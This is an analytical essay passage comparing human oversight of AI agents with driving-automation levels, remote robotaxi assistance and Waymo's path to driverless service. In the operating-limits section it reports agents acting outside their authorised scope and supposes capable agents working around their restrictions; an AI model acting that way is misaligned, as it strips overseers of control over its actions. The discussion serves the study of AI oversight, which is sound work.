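A driver who glances up and sees a stationary lorry ahead knows immediately what is wrong. Driving is a bounded task, and nearly everyone agrees on what counts as a collision. Someone who asks an agent to research a market or restructure a program may have no clear idea what a correct result looks like. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues saw people change their idea of a correct answer as the agent worked.

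Checking is therefore much of the work, and people are tempted to skip it when it is hard. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that users defer more to an AI system as its output becomes harder to verify. Anthropic's data may show the same tendency, with people involved in 87% of the actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex ones. But long tasks have too many steps for anyone to approve each one, which could explain some of the difference.

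Software is one of the easier kinds of agent work to supervise, because a developer can run a program and see whether it works. A failed test alerts the developer much as a request to intervene alerts a Level 3 user. If the tests miss a defect, the reviewer has to notice it unaided, like a Level 2 driver. Legal advice and business strategy have few equivalent tests, and Anthropic cautions that its findings from coding may not apply to such fields.

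### One person and many agents

A driver supervises one car, while a developer may run several agents at once. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines the public code of 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. Colleagues reviewed fewer than 30% of the pull requests from people who run many agents, whom the paper calls "fleet operators", compared with about 80% of pull requests written without AI. But colleagues were already reviewing only about 50% of the same group's pull requests in early 2024, before these tools were in use, so the fall from 50% is a better measure of what changed than the gap with 80%.

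People who help robotaxis remotely are a closer parallel to people who supervise AI agents than drivers are. The National Transport Commission's *Automated vehicle safety reforms*, an Australian policy document, defines *remote driving* as a distant person controlling the vehicle and doing part or all of the driving. In *remote assistance*, the vehicle continues to drive itself. Darcyne Foldenauer, director of the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, explains in AutoVision News' *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving* that the driving system detects something unusual and requests guidance, and the assistant tells it how to proceed without taking over.

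Each vehicle needs help only occasionally and can wait safely for an answer, so one remote assistant can help several vehicles, and nobody has to catch a mistake within a second or two. Coding agents already stop to ask for help in a similar way. Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it stops to ask more often than its users interrupt it.

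The arrangement fails if agents make too many requests. Suppose one person looks after ten agents, each agent asks three questions an hour, and each question takes four minutes to understand and answer. The person then has two hours of work every hour. Either the agents wait, or the person answers faster and thinks less. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the typical reviewer's approvals without comment doubled, while reviews with comments stayed at about three a month.

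Remote assistance also depends on the system detecting when it needs help. A robotaxi won't request help if it misjudges a junction without detecting the error, and the same is true of an agent that misunderstands its task. Having people watch everything instead would bring back the problem of lapsing attention. Future Transport News' *why every robotaxi needs a backseat driver* warns that remote operators who watch several video feeds are especially prone to such lapses, and that there is no agreed global standard for training or licensing them. In August 2026 the consortium published its own training guidance, SAE International's *AVSC Best Practice for ADS Remote Assistance Training and Human Factors* (2026).

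### An agent's operating limits

A Level 3 or Level 4 driving feature must detect and enforce the limits of its own operational design domain. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that some of their agents had acted outside their authorised scope. Under J3016 this would not by itself disqualify an agent from Level 4, because the level depends on what the developer designed the system to do. But a customer would take "Level 4" to mean that nobody has to watch for the agent leaving its domain, which is wrong if the agent can do so without stopping.

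A developer could answer that the model is only one part of the system. The software around it can block network access or withhold passwords, just as a robotaxi's software keeps the car inside a mapped area. "Level 4" might then correctly describe an agent together with its restrictions, as long as those restrictions work, but not the same model without them.

Keeping an agent within limits may also be harder than keeping a car within them. A car usually reaches the edge of its domain because fog comes down or the motorway ends, and it doesn't try to get around the boundary. An agent that is good at working around obstacles, as Feng and colleagues expect agents at their Level 5 to be, may also try to work around its restrictions.

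Level 4 would also require an equivalent of the minimal risk condition. Stopping is often enough for an agent that edits text. But stopping halfway through moving a customer database may leave some records in the old system and some in the new, so the agent would need to finish the move or restore the original first.

### Two readings of Waymo's choice

One can draw opposite conclusions for AI agents from Waymo's decision not to rely on a driver.

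The first is that developers should skip the supervised stage and go straight to unsupervised agents. If people refuse only 13.6% of dangerous commands, their approval adds delay but little safety, and it falsely reassures everyone else. In the dermatology experiment, physicians lowered the model's accuracy when they had the final word. A person who clicks "approve" may also take the blame for a failure they had little chance of preventing.

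The second is that developers should withhold autonomy until an agent can handle its own failures. This is closer to what Waymo did, which was to keep paid test drivers in its cars for years and offer the public rides without them only once the car could perform the fallback itself.

Withholding autonomy has a downside, because supervised systems can be useful before they are ready to work alone. The physicians did better with a fallible model than without one. It is also unclear how a developer would show that a general agent can handle its own failures. Waymo could compare its injury crashes per mile with those of human drivers in the same cities, but there is no such benchmark for an agent whose tasks range from writing code to negotiating contracts.

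The second reading is more persuasive when a mistake can't be undone or harms people who never agreed to the risk, as in a motorway crash. It is much less persuasive for a draft that its author can check and throw away.
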